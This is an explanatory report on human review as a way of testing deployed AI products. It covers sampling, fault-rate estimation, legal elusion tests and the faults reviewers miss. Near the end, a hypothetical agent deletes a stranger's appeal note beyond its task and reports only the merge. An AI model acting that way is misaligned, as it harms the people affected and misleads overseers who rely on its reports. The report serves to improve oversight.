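# Human-in-the-loop review as a test of deployed AI products

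## What human-in-the-loop review is and when it counts as a test

In human-in-the-loop review, people examine an AI product's output while the product is in use, and either record a verdict on it or change what happens to it. Examples include a caseworker correcting an AI-drafted letter before posting it, and an inspector grading a hundred old letters against a checklist. The arrangement is common in business. The AI Verify Foundation (2025), a Singaporean body concerned with AI testing, ran a pilot on 17 uses of large language models, and 12 of them had a human in the loop.

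In this report, an output is a single answer, summary, score, decision or completed action that the product produces. The supplier provides the product, and the customer is the organisation that buys and uses it. Reviewers judge outputs by a written standard called the rubric. A fault is any way an output fails that standard, and a serious fault is one marked in the rubric as able to cause real harm. The fault rate is the share of all outputs in a period that have a fault.

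In an invented example, a welfare agency buys an AI assistant that drafts replies to the public's questions about benefits. It drafts 20,000 replies a month, and staff can edit each one before they send it. Reading them all at three minutes each would take 1,000 hours a month, or the full-time work of roughly seven people. Occasionally, a draft gives the wrong deadline for an appeal.

### Three jobs that come apart

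A member of staff who opens that draft can do three useful things, though she usually doesn't do all of them. She can stop the wrong deadline from going out, which is approval review, meaning review before an output takes effect. She can help measure how well the assistant works, which is test review. She can also provide a correction (an edit, a rejection or a replacement) that the supplier uses to change the product.

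A clerk who reads and approves every letter an AI assistant drafts, but records nothing, may still review them very well, and many organisations ask for no more. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) treats review as complete when a responsible person confirms that the output is correct, appropriate for use and "something they are willing to stand behind". A review log is optional, and for many uses an ordinary sign-off, such as sending the document or closing the ticket, is enough. Making someone answerable for each output is reasonable, but without a log there is no record from which to count errors. If the agency asks in December how often the assistant gets deadlines wrong, the clerk can offer only an impression. The files also don't show whether she checked a letter line by line or sent it unread.

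If the software keeps both the draft and the letter as sent, the agency can compare them and calculate an override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change or reject. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), the framework that testers across the UK government share, lists this rate among the things a team should be able to measure before launch. Boban warns that a high rate may mean either that staff distrust the system or that the model performs badly. A low rate may mean that the drafts are good or that staff are showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Reviewers also make many edits that don't correct faults, such as softening a phrase or adding a greeting.

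An auditor who reads 400 of last month's letters can't stop any of them, because they have all reached claimants, though the agency can write again to the people it misinformed. If he chose the 400 properly, he can estimate how often the letters are wrong. His notes can also give the supplier something to use if they record the right deadline and the rule behind it. If he writes only "wrong", the supplier learns the error rate but has very little to work with.

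A claimant may also click thumbs-down under a reply. The click doesn't stop anything, and it is hard to tell from it whether the reply was wrong or was a correct refusal that the claimant didn't want to hear. Someone wrongly told that a payment is on its way has no reason to click. The claimant, not a reviewer, also chooses which replies to rate. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of practitioners at three US government workshops, and one participant expected that people would ignore automatic requests for feedback, or that only the unhappy ones would answer.

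There is some evidence that users and trained judges see different things. In a pilot evaluation of chatbots, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) scored the same kind of everyday use twice, once from expert annotators' labels and once from users' questionnaires. Scores ran up to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. A travel planner scored 3.06 from annotators and 1.67 from users, and a meal planner scored 3.56 and 2.03. The order flipped for a chatbot meant to discuss television without spoilers, which scored 3.58 from annotators and 5.00 from users. The two groups answered different questions, so the gaps don't show who was right, but they make it unwise to substitute one score for the other. A user's thumbs-down is best treated as a sign of where an auditor should look.

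"In the loop" also has a narrower commercial meaning. *What's 'human in the loop' and why does it matter*, an article by Zaizi, a firm that builds AI into government services, defines a human in the loop as someone who reviews, corrects and approves outputs before they take effect. A human on the loop watches while the AI handles the whole process, and can step in. Ezel's contract template, *Human-in-the-Loop Requirements Agreement*, makes much the same distinction. The benefits agency would move from "in" to "on" if the assistant sent its own replies while a supervisor watched the queue and could shut the assistant off. In this narrower sense the auditor is not in the loop, although he may be the only person who knows the fault rate. So a law or contract that requires "a human in the loop" can leave open whether someone must approve outputs, watch the system or audit it.

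### What makes a review a test

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard, defines testing as the "strictly specified determination" of one or more measurable characteristics by a specified, repeatable procedure. NIST treats testing as one method of evaluation, a broader activity that still requires documented criteria and a documented method. By these definitions, the clerk's silent approval is neither a test nor an evaluation.

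One requirement for review to count as a test is that somebody defines the set of outputs the result will describe. The definition needs care because "March's replies" could mean the drafts the assistant wrote or the letters staff sent. If 5% of drafts have a fault and staff repair half of those, the fault rate is 5% for the drafts and 2.5% for the letters. The 5% describes the product, while the 2.5% describes the product and the staff together. A customer may well want both figures, but a supplier who reports 2.5% as the product's fault rate is taking credit for work the customer's staff did.

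*How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from the UK's Central Digital and Data Office, draws a related distinction in confusingly different terms. It uses "testing" to mean assessing the whole system, including its interfaces and infrastructure, and "evaluation" to mean assessing the model inside it. NIST's usage is more helpful for review because it depends on how people do the work, not on which part of the system they look at.

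The review also needs a rule for choosing which outputs to read. A reviewer who picks whatever looks interesting will end up with a fault rate for interesting letters. (How to choose, and how many, is a matter of sampling.)

A rubric can be used for either verification or validation, which NIST's outline treats as separate. Verification checks a product against its specification, while validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. "The reply states the deadline in the current regulations" is a rubric line for verification. "A claimant could act on this reply without phoning us" is closer to validation, and writing it takes someone who knows the agency's work. A supplier working alone will tend to write lines for verification.

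Reviewers then have to record a verdict on every output they read, including the sound ones, so that a failure rate can be calculated. They also need a way to record that they cannot tell. In NIST's chatbot pilot, annotators had to say whether an application had broken its guardrail, a rule about what it may and may not reveal. Before calibration, 111 of the 741 answers to that question (15%) were "unable to determine". A form with only "yes" and "no" would have recorded those answers as one or the other.

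The last requirement is that someone decides beforehand what will follow from a bad result. NIST's definition of testing does not include this, and a measurement that nobody uses is still a measurement. But a product in use keeps producing outputs while the results go unread. Even with a sample and a rubric, a review is a test in name only if no one is obliged to read its results. Participants complained to Rao and colleagues that it was often unclear what anyone was supposed to do once monitoring had found an anomaly.

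The results of even a proper test apply only to the period it covered, so a fault rate measured in March may not hold in later months. NIST cautions that evaluation results are time-bound, especially for AI, because the environment changes and some systems change too.

### Review among the other ways of testing

Testing before release runs the product on prepared inputs, often with known right answers, under controlled conditions. These tests are easy to repeat, but Rao and colleagues point out that controlled conditions cannot account for the variety of real use, and that the same input may produce different outputs.

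Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail. In NIST's pilot, the red teamers had instructions to break the guardrails, while the field testers planned a meal or a trip. A red teamer's success proves that a failure is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary claimant will encounter it.

Automated monitoring uses software to track signals such as response times, error logs or changes in the kinds of questions coming in. It can cover all 20,000 replies, but it checks only what someone thought to measure, so it may miss a wrong date in a fluent letter.

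User ratings are verdicts from people who choose themselves and have no rubric.

Official guidance gives people two roles in testing. In the first, they evaluate the product's outputs. Boban advises teams to test generative AI with both automatic metrics and human evaluation of qualities such as correctness, tone and relevance, because the outputs are open-ended. In the second, human control of the product is itself tested. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* requires agencies to verify before release that human oversight and control work. After release, agencies must keep assessing how effective the oversight is and make sure that operators understand when, why and how to intervene. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also treats human-machine teaming as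 an area to test. Boban warns that staff who serve as "safety backstops" can lose the skills they need for that role.

Under the Australian rules, agencies must test periodically after deployment and have a framework for managing any issues, but feeding what they learn back into the system's development is only a recommendation. An agency could therefore meet every binding requirement on that list without doing the third job, supplying corrections that change the product.

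It is unsettled how much of the work people should do. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26* advises automating as much as practicable because manual testing with sufficient coverage is not feasible. The AI Verify Foundation concluded from its pilot that the human expert's role is "still paramount". These positions are more compatible than they seem, since a machine can grade 20,000 replies only after somebody has decided what a good reply is. Still, Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question. Even the definitions of testing and evaluation are unsettled, and NIST asked the public to comment on them when it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a method for organisations to assemble their own assessments.

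### Five conditions

For a review to find a fault and improve the product, five things have to happen. With the wrong appeal deadline as the fault, they are:

1. Someone selects that reply for review.
2. The fault is visible, meaning that the reviewer could detect it from the reply and whatever else is on the desk, such as the regulations or the claimant's file.
3. The reviewer notices it.
4. The reviewer judges it correctly, as a fault of the right seriousness and not as a matter of style.
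5. Someone acts, by fixing the letter, changing the assistant, or both.

Review loses some faults at each step, and the losses multiply. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 1,000 of the month's 20,000 drafts have a fault, and that staff look at every draft. The fault is visible in 800 of the 1,000, staff notice 600 of those, and they judge 450 of those correctly and fix them. Each step loses only 20% to 25% of the faults that reach it, but 550 faulty letters still go out. Suppose an auditor who misses faults at the same rates then checks 400 drafts at random. About 20 will be faulty and he will record about 9, so he will report a fault rate of 2.25% when the true rate is 5% (leaving aside any sound drafts he marks as faulty by mistake).

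The same weaknesses have different consequences for the two reviewers. Every fault the staff miss reaches a claimant. The auditor can miss some faults and still help improve the product, because an assistant's faults often repeat. If the assistant gives the same wrong deadline in 300 replies a month, a random sample of 400 drafts will contain about six of them, and one correct verdict may be enough to get the fault fixed, if it reaches somebody who can change the assistant.

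## Choosing which outputs to review and estimating the fault rate

An auditor who reads 400 of the month's 20,000 drafts wants to draw conclusions about the other 19,600. Whether he can depends mostly on how he picked the 400. We assume for now that his verdicts are always right, since correcting for reviewers' mistakes is a separate calculation.

### What a random sample supports

In a simple random sample, every draft has the same chance of selection. To draw one, someone exports a list of all the drafts' reference numbers and a computer picks 400 at random. Shortcuts can make the sample unrepresentative. The first 400 drafts of the month may all come before a change in the benefit rules, and 400 drafts from one office reflect only that office's claimants.

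Say the auditor finds 8 faulty drafts. His best estimate of the fault rate is 8/400, or 2%, but another 400 drafts might easily have contained 5 faults or 12. A confidence interval puts a range on this uncertainty. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, gives a range containing the true rate about 95% of the time. The simplest version, where $\hat p$ is the share of faults in the sample and $n$ is the number of drafts read, is

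$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

This gives 0.6% to 3.4%. Unfortunately, the formula works badly for rates near zero, which is where a decent product's fault rate should be. If the auditor finds no faults at all, the margin shrinks to nothing, as if he had proved the product perfect. The Wilson interval, which the statistician E. B. Wilson published in 1927, doesn't have this problem:

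$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 8 faults in 400, the numerator is 0.0248 ± 0.0145 and the denominator is 1.0096, so the interval runs from about 1.0% to 3.9%. Between about 200 and 780 of the month's drafts are therefore faulty.

That is a wide range for 20 hours of reading, and halving it would take about four times as many drafts. The size of the month's output hardly affects the range, as long as the sample is a small part of it. A sample of 400 from 200,000 drafts would give almost the same interval. Under a rule such as "review 5% of outputs", a small customer might therefore read only 50 drafts, which is too few, while a large one would possibly read more than it needs to.

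### No faults, and rare faults

If the auditor reads 300 drafts and finds no faults, the fault rate could still be as high as about 1%. By the rule of three, the upper 95% limit after $n$ outputs with no faults is roughly $3/n$. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 sound drafts in a row would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make that result even less likely. To support a claim of fewer than 1 fault in 1,000, he would need to read 3,000 drafts and find no faults, which would take 150 hours at three minutes each.

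| Drafts read | Reading time | 95% interval if 2% of the sample is faulty | Upper limit if no draft is faulty | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 hours | 0.6% to 7.0% | 3% | 99% |
| 400 | 20 hours | 1.0% to 3.9% | 0.75% | 96% |
| 1,600 | 80 hours | 1.4% to 2.8% | 0.19% | 85% |

The last column shows that random review is a poor way to find a rare fault, though it can put an upper limit on how common the fault is. A fault in 1 reply in 10,000 affects about two of the agency's drafts a month, and a sample of 400 will contain neither of them about 96% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor would have to read around 30,000 drafts, which is more than the assistant writes in a month.

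The same problem affects small groups of outputs. If 5% of the drafts concern appeals, a random sample of 400 will include about 20 of them. If reviewers find no faults in those 20, the fault rate in appeal replies could still be as high as 14%, and these are the replies in which a wrong deadline does harm.

### Reading the riskiest outputs first

Reading outputs at random takes a lot of reviewers' time, so an organisation may prefer to send them the outputs that look risky. Suppose the benefits assistant gives each of 20,000 drafts a confidence score, and the agency flags the 2,000 with the lowest scores. If 10% of the flagged drafts are faulty (200 drafts) and 1.1% of the other 18,000 are faulty (198 drafts), the true fault rate is 398 in 20,000, or about 2%.

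Reviewing only the flagged drafts is a good use of staff time if the aim is to stop faulty letters, because one flagged draft in ten is faulty, compared with one in fifty overall. But it badly overestimates the overall fault rate, since the logged rate is 10%, and reviewers never see 198 of the 398 faults. It also can't detect a decline confined to the confident drafts, which aren't reviewed. If their fault rate rose from 1.1% to 3%, the overall rate would nearly double to 3.7%, but the logged rate would still be 10%.

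Real models do make confident mistakes. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked each of three small open models roughly 6,100 questions on company filings, then repeated every question the model got wrong, and a sample of the others, eight more times. Wang counted an answer as confident if all eight repeats agreed with it. About 62% of the wrong answers from Qwen3-8B were confident, as were 44% of those from Gemma-2-9B and 13% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. Reviewing only unsure answers would therefore miss most of Qwen's errors but few of Llama's. Larger models may behave differently, but a customer can't tell how often its own product's errors are confident without reading some of the confident answers.

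Better risk scores help reviewers find more errors in the same time. Wang compared several ways of choosing which fifth of Qwen3-8B's answers to review. Random choice caught 20% of the errors, and ranking the answers by the model's own assessment of whether each was true caught 37%. The best method, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations), caught 45%, more than twice as many as random choice but still less than half of the errors. The probe also requires access to the model's internals, which customers who rent a model online usually lack, and it lost accuracy when Wang moved it between two sets of financial questions.

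*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that an output's priority for review should depend on the chance of an error, the error's impact, the effort needed to review it and whether a reviewer can do anything about it. Three minutes of review are probably better used on a draft with a 5% chance of a wrong appeal deadline than on one with a 30% chance of a clumsy greeting. On the paper's benchmark, ranking by risk alone and ranking by this broader value scored nearly the same on one measure when reviewers could read 20% of the answers. The broader ranking did better on another measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix.

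### Weighting the results

The agency can give risky drafts extra attention and still get a sound estimate, provided it reads some of the others too. In stratified sampling, it divides the outputs into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on language models for code, sets out the standard estimate:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_{p} \frac{N_p}{N}\cdot\frac{s_p}{n_p}$$

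For each stratum $p$, $s_p/n_p$ is the share of reviewed outputs that are faulty, and $N_p/N$ is the stratum's share of all outputs. Suppose flagged drafts make up 10% of all outputs, and reviewers find 20 faults in 200 flagged drafts and 2 in 200 unflagged drafts. Pooling the two samples gives 22 in 400, or 5.5%, which is far too high. Weighting them gives 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.9%, which is close to the true rate.

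Each flagged draft had a 1-in-10 chance of selection, so each one reviewed represents 10 drafts. Each unflagged draft had a 1-in-90 chance, so each one reviewed represents 90. The same weighting works when every output has its own chance of selection, and statisticians call that version the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. A drawback is that one fault among the unflagged drafts changes the estimate a lot. With three such faults instead of two, the estimate would have been 2.35%.

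Because of this, stratifying doesn't automatically make the estimate more precise. With the true rates in the example, reading 200 flagged and 200 unflagged drafts is only about as precise as reading 400 chosen at random, though it finds around 22 faults for the supplier to study instead of 8. The most precise split is about 100 flagged and 300 unflagged drafts, which gives the same precision as roughly 500 random ones. Stratifying also lets the agency review more drafts from small groups. It can make appeal replies a stratum and read 200 of them, instead of the 20 that a random sample would have included.

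Every output needs some chance of being selected for review, however safe it looks, because weighting cannot correct for a stratum in which no outputs were reviewed. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which examines the risks of using language models to label text, describes a method that follows this principle. A model predicts where the labels are likely to be wrong, and people check texts in proportion to the predicted error. The method also mixes in 10% uniform random sampling for stability.

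### Why complaints can't stand in for a sample

The auditor can't weight complaints as he can flagged drafts. He set the drafts' chance of selection at 1 in 10, but nobody knows how likely a claimant with a wrong deadline is to complain, and that likelihood varies from one fault to another.

The fault rate can't be calculated from complaints alone. Suppose the agency receives complaints about 100 replies, and 40 of those replies are faulty. Neither 40% nor 40 in 20,000 is the fault rate. If complaints double the next month, the assistant may have got worse, or the agency may have moved the complaints form to its front page. User ratings have the same defect. So do the cases that staff escalate, because staff pass on what seems difficult or odd.

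Pinterest has compared estimates from sampling with user reports in a related setting, where people rather than an AI product supply much of the content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Across policies, the estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. One reason the paper gives for not relying on reports is that some users don't report content they were looking for.

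The agency can still include complaints in the estimate. It puts the 100 replies that drew a complaint in their own stratum and reads them all, so each represents only itself. Then it samples the other 19,900 at random.

### The elusion test in legal disclosure

Lawyers have long faced this problem. In US litigation, each side must hand over the relevant documents it holds, sometimes from a collection of millions. Software narrows the collection, either by keyword or through technology-assisted review, in which a model learns from reviewers' decisions and ranks the remaining documents. The documents the software excludes are called the null set. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the null set, and the share that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate. The benefits agency could run much the same test by sampling the drafts that nobody flagged.

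The parties in a 2018 case, *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, disagreed about whether to sample the null set at all. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample. The defendants proposed that the sides talk if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that some category of documents was missing. That procedure would have relied on complaints from the plaintiffs, who hadn't seen the documents.

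A 2023 order in a patent dispute, *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, shows the uses and limits of an elusion test. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. By the time of the order, the null set had grown to 662,502 documents, and the special master (a court-appointed official) estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained in it. The company's latest production had contained 54. A single new search term then turned up 28 more documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample.

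The special master took this as a reason to doubt the test and ordered the company to review the results of a further search. The order seems sensible, but the doubt is partly misplaced, because a random sample of that size would miss all 28 documents about 89% of the time even if no one made a mistake. The test's weaker point is the figure of 530, because the sample contained only two relevant documents and the Wilson interval for the null set runs from about 150 to about 2,000.

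A sample of about 2,400 is customary in the field. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces the number 2,399 to a 95% confidence level with a 2% margin of error, and describes an "odd fixation" on it. A margin of two percentage points is of little use when the rate itself is 0.08%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that describing samples by their margin of error makes the results look more precise than they are. It especially criticizes applying that margin to recall, the share of all relevant documents that the whole review found. The agency's equivalent of recall is the share of faulty drafts that its reviewers caught.

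Elusion tests can also miss relevant documents that a reviewer opened and wrongly set aside, because the null set in technology-assisted review often includes only documents that no person has read. *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018), an order from the United States District Court, N.D. Illinois, required a sample that covered both kinds of document. The sample contained 500 documents that the review had marked relevant, 500 that people had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that the software had excluded. An expert judged all 3,000 without knowing which group any document came from, and the parties scaled each group's result up to the group's full size.

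*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an ACEDS article by Douglas Forrest, who has advised plaintiffs' lawyers on such disputes, works through an invented case with those sample sizes. Out of 5 million documents, people have marked 250,000 relevant and 750,000 irrelevant, and the software has left 4 million unread. The expert finds 450 relevant documents in the sample from those marked relevant, 200 in the sample from those marked irrelevant and 40 in the sample from those left unread. Scaled up to the full groups, these become 225,000, 300,000 and 80,000. With an elusion test alone, estimated recall would be 76%, because all 250,000 would be treated as correctly found and only the 80,000 as missed. With all three groups included, recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

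Actual reviews have shown gaps nearly as large. In a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, discussed in Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, a 24-person team used ranking software to review 45,004 documents. The elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the software reported 100% recall. According to ACEDS, a blind expert review of a random sample from the whole collection estimated recall at 64%. ACEDS also lists five results from a 2024 comparison in which the elusion method overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points.

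eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that a New Jersey judge refused to let a company exclude documents that had been through quality control from its validation, and ordered it to sample from the full collection. For the benefits agency, this would mean that the auditor samples both the drafts staff have already approved and those they never opened, without knowing which are which.

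### What better selection saves

Recent work on products in use suggests that selecting outputs by risk and then weighting the results can save a lot of reviewing, but only under the right conditions. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026, both at Amazon) tested several methods on classifiers, which sort cases into categories. Importance sampling gives cases with higher risk scores a higher chance of selection, and the combined method, which the paper favors, does this within strata. One proprietary model had a fault rate of 0.44%, so 500 random cases would contain about two faults. With 500 labels, the combined method was 6.32 times as efficient as random sampling, so those labels were equivalent to roughly 3,160 random ones. Stratifying alone was 2.57 times as efficient, and importance sampling alone 4.18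 times. With 2,500 labels, the combined method was 4.53 times as efficient as random sampling, slightly behind importance sampling alone at 4.86.

The efficiency gains were much smaller elsewhere. On a credit model that was wrong 19% of the time, the combined method was only 1.42 times as efficient as random sampling, because a random sample of the model's outputs already contains many faults. On a small breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone was slightly less efficient than random sampling (0.92 times) because the risk score predicted the errors poorly. An assistant that writes letters may not have a score as informative as a classifier's, so the figure of 6.32 is best read as what is possible when faults are rare and the score predicts them well.

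At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues have run a similar system daily for over a year. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score, and a small constant ensures that every item can be selected. A language model labels the sample, and people check some of its labels. In three policy areas, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times.

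In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that selecting items by risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46% for the same number of labels. Squaring the score, which tilts selection further towards risky items, narrowed it by roughly another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the plain score had, because a few rarely chosen items carried very large weights. When the researchers made the score progressively worse at telling violations from acceptable content, the interval widened by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. With weighting, a bad risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, which is a strong reason to prefer this design to reviewing only what the score flags.

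A model's ratings can also reduce the number of human reviews needed, if people still review a random part of the sample and the estimate uses their reviews to correct the model's ratings. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates that 65 human reviews plus 2,000 model ratings can be as precise as 200 human reviews alone if the model's ratings explain 70% of the variation in the human ones. If they explain none of it, all 200 human reviews are necessary. Assigning more of the human reviews to the kinds of output on which the model predicts human ratings poorly can reduce the number further. In Kim's calculations, this cut human reviews by up to 12.9% when the model's ratings were good for one kind of output and nearly useless for the other, but by barely 2% when the difference was moderate.

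## Which faults a reviewer can see in an output

Suppose the auditor's sample includes the letter with the wrong appeal deadline, and he is alert, unhurried and expert in the benefit rules. The letter gives the claimant until 14 March. He can't tell from the letter alone that the date is wrong, because the deadline runs from the date of the decision and the decision notice is in another file.

Even an attentive reviewer can find only some faults from the output alone. Finding the others requires comparing the output with its source, checking a record of the product's steps, looking across many outputs, or seeing what happens later.

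### Faults in the output itself

A careful reader can see from a letter alone that it gives two different deadlines, takes a breezy tone with a bereaved claimant, or tells someone to post their only copy of a document. AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note, make stranger errors of this kind. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, and one note recorded a body temperature of 13.7°C. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into the Dutch word for plant care, and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a statement that the patient reported no fun. Another draft advised continuing chemotherapy, which is not a cardiologist's decision.

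A person can object to a fault that no one foresaw, while an automated check for listed faults will pass it. AI models can also find unlisted faults. Fox and colleagues gave models eleven known kinds of error to look for, plus an open instruction to look for anything else. In one error the models found, which fits no published category, a doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the idea, but the note recorded the splint as applied.

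People also judge outputs by the norms of their profession. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* assessed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages against standards for how doctors should communicate. Of 139 replies in the general category, 37% had a weakness in gathering information, such as a missing follow-up question, and 7% had a weakness in responding to emotion. Checking facts would not reveal that a reply failed to ask how long a patient's pain had lasted. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 encounters and found that clinicians mostly corrected facts, but also added details that their specialty expects and changed how certain a diagnosis sounded.

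### Faults that show beside the source

Invented citations are a useful test of review because a reviewer can check a citation simply by looking the work up. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 invented citations from 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Only two citations were recognisable mainly by leftover placeholder text, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname", which anyone could spot on the page. Another 66 were complete inventions, and 27 mixed real details with false ones. At least 29 of the 100 also carried a genuine identifier or link that led to an unrelated paper, so a reviewer who clicked it and saw a real article could still be fooled.

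These figures don't give a detection rate, because they leave out any invented citations that reviewers caught. Many reviewers may not have looked, since 77% of the 30 surveyed for *GhostCite* (2026) said they don't check references thoroughly. Reading more carefully might not have helped much. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) argues that, at present, only readers whose expertise closely matches the cited work may notice an invented citation.

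Software can look up citations, but people still have to check the ones it flags. *GhostCite* ran a tool over 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers, and the tool flagged 2,530 citations. Searching for these by hand took about a month. More than half (1,301) were valid, 739 were invalid, and the rest pointed to websites and other non-academic sources.

A genuine source may also fail to support the statement that cites it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages. A doctor reading the Overview alone could judge the advice, but not whether the sources supported it. The researchers could score only 12,175 of 24,060 statements against a source,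 because the others had no citation or depended on a page they couldn't recover.

How well reviewers catch wrong answers also depends on the form in which they get the source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check AI-generated answers about three science articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third an AI-written explanation of the answer. Overall accuracy was similar, at 86%, 83% and 81% respectively. But the explanation group accepted far more answers, and the published averages imply that it caught only about 40% of the wrong ones, compared with roughly 75% for the full article and 80% for the paragraphs.

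The paragraphs came from the article, so they could contradict a wrong answer. The explanations came from a model instructed to justify the answer, although it sometimes produced arguments against a wrong one. The benefits auditor should therefore have the regulations and the decision notice, not an AI's account of why the letter is right.

### What the output leaves out

Suppose a patient tells her doctor she is allergic to penicillin, and the AI scribe writes a fluent note that is accurate in every sentence but omits the allergy. A reviewer can see the gap if the note has an allergies field that was left blank, but otherwise nothing on the page looks wrong.

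Fox and colleagues found a real case much like this. The doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. Errors in allergies and medication lists were the largest group in the study, with 111 of the 618 findings. These represented about 47 distinct errors, since several checks often found the same one. Some errors added unsupported information instead of omitting it. For example, one note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, although the patient's answer was inaudible on the recording. AI models verified the findings against the transcripts. Two clinicians then checked separate samples of the findings; one upheld 20 of 21 and the other upheld all 12.

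A reviewer needs the transcript to notice a missing allergy, but reviewers often miss omissions even when they have the source. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had three clinicians complete 75 reviews of AI-written medical summaries. The clinicians could see the source and were asked to highlight important content that the summary lacked. Without help, they found 50.4% of the omissions. When software flagged source sentences whose content was probably missing from the summary, the clinicians themselves found 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. The clinicians and the flags together covered 79.0%. Reviews took about 11 minutes with or without the flags. Some of the missed omissions probably reflect disagreement about what is important, because an AI model made the list of omissions and clinicians didn't fully agree with it or with each other.

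Reviewers with a less specific task may do worse. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to *One note in three*, cites an experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. This comparison doesn't support the idea that omissions are especially hard for human reviewers to find, although *For the record*, a review of the research on AI scribes, plausibly suggests that they may be, because the reader has to recognise what is absent.

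AI judges, which are models that grade another model's outputs, do detect additions and alterations more often than omissions. In the companion paper, eight judge designs scored faulty notes and sound versions of the same notes. They scored the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the fault was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%.

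A list of facts to look for helps a reviewer find omissions, because "Does the note mention penicillin?" is much easier to answer than "Is anything missing?" Detection rates in the companion paper were still low, however. A system that listed the facts in the transcript and checked the note for each one caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. A cheaper version caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

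People can also work from a list of possible omissions. In *OmitEHR* (2026), software proposed ten for each of 25 AI-written hospital summaries, and two clinicians judged them independently. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten per summary, and both confirmed 2.8.

The list should come from the transcript, not from a doctor's own note of the same consultation. In the companion paper, all 98 clinician-written notes had at least one material discrepancy when compared with their transcripts.

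A doctor who has just seen the patient can also check the note against memory, which an auditor reading it months later can't do. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Fox and colleagues), 31 physicians assessed 356 AI-drafted notes from their own clinics and reported accidental omissions in 18% of them. *From authoring to editing* points out that studies of scribes in clinics have measured time and workload rather than how often doctors catch such errors, so the rate in everyday use is unclear.

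Omissions can also make a fault rate look lower than it is. In *LLM_annotate*, Rosenbusch (2026) had a language model list the characters' actions in the script of *The Simpsons Movie*, then reviewed 100 of the entries and rated 95% of them correct. The review couldn't count actions the model had missed. A benefits agency's auditors would also miss omissions if they checked every sentence in a letter but never asked what the letter should have contained.

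### An agent's steps

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching, editing files or sending messages. Suppose the benefits agency asks an agent to merge a claimant's two duplicate records. The agent correctly reports that it has merged them, but during the task it also opened a stranger's file and deleted a note about a pending appeal. A reviewer who sees only the report will miss both faults and pass it.

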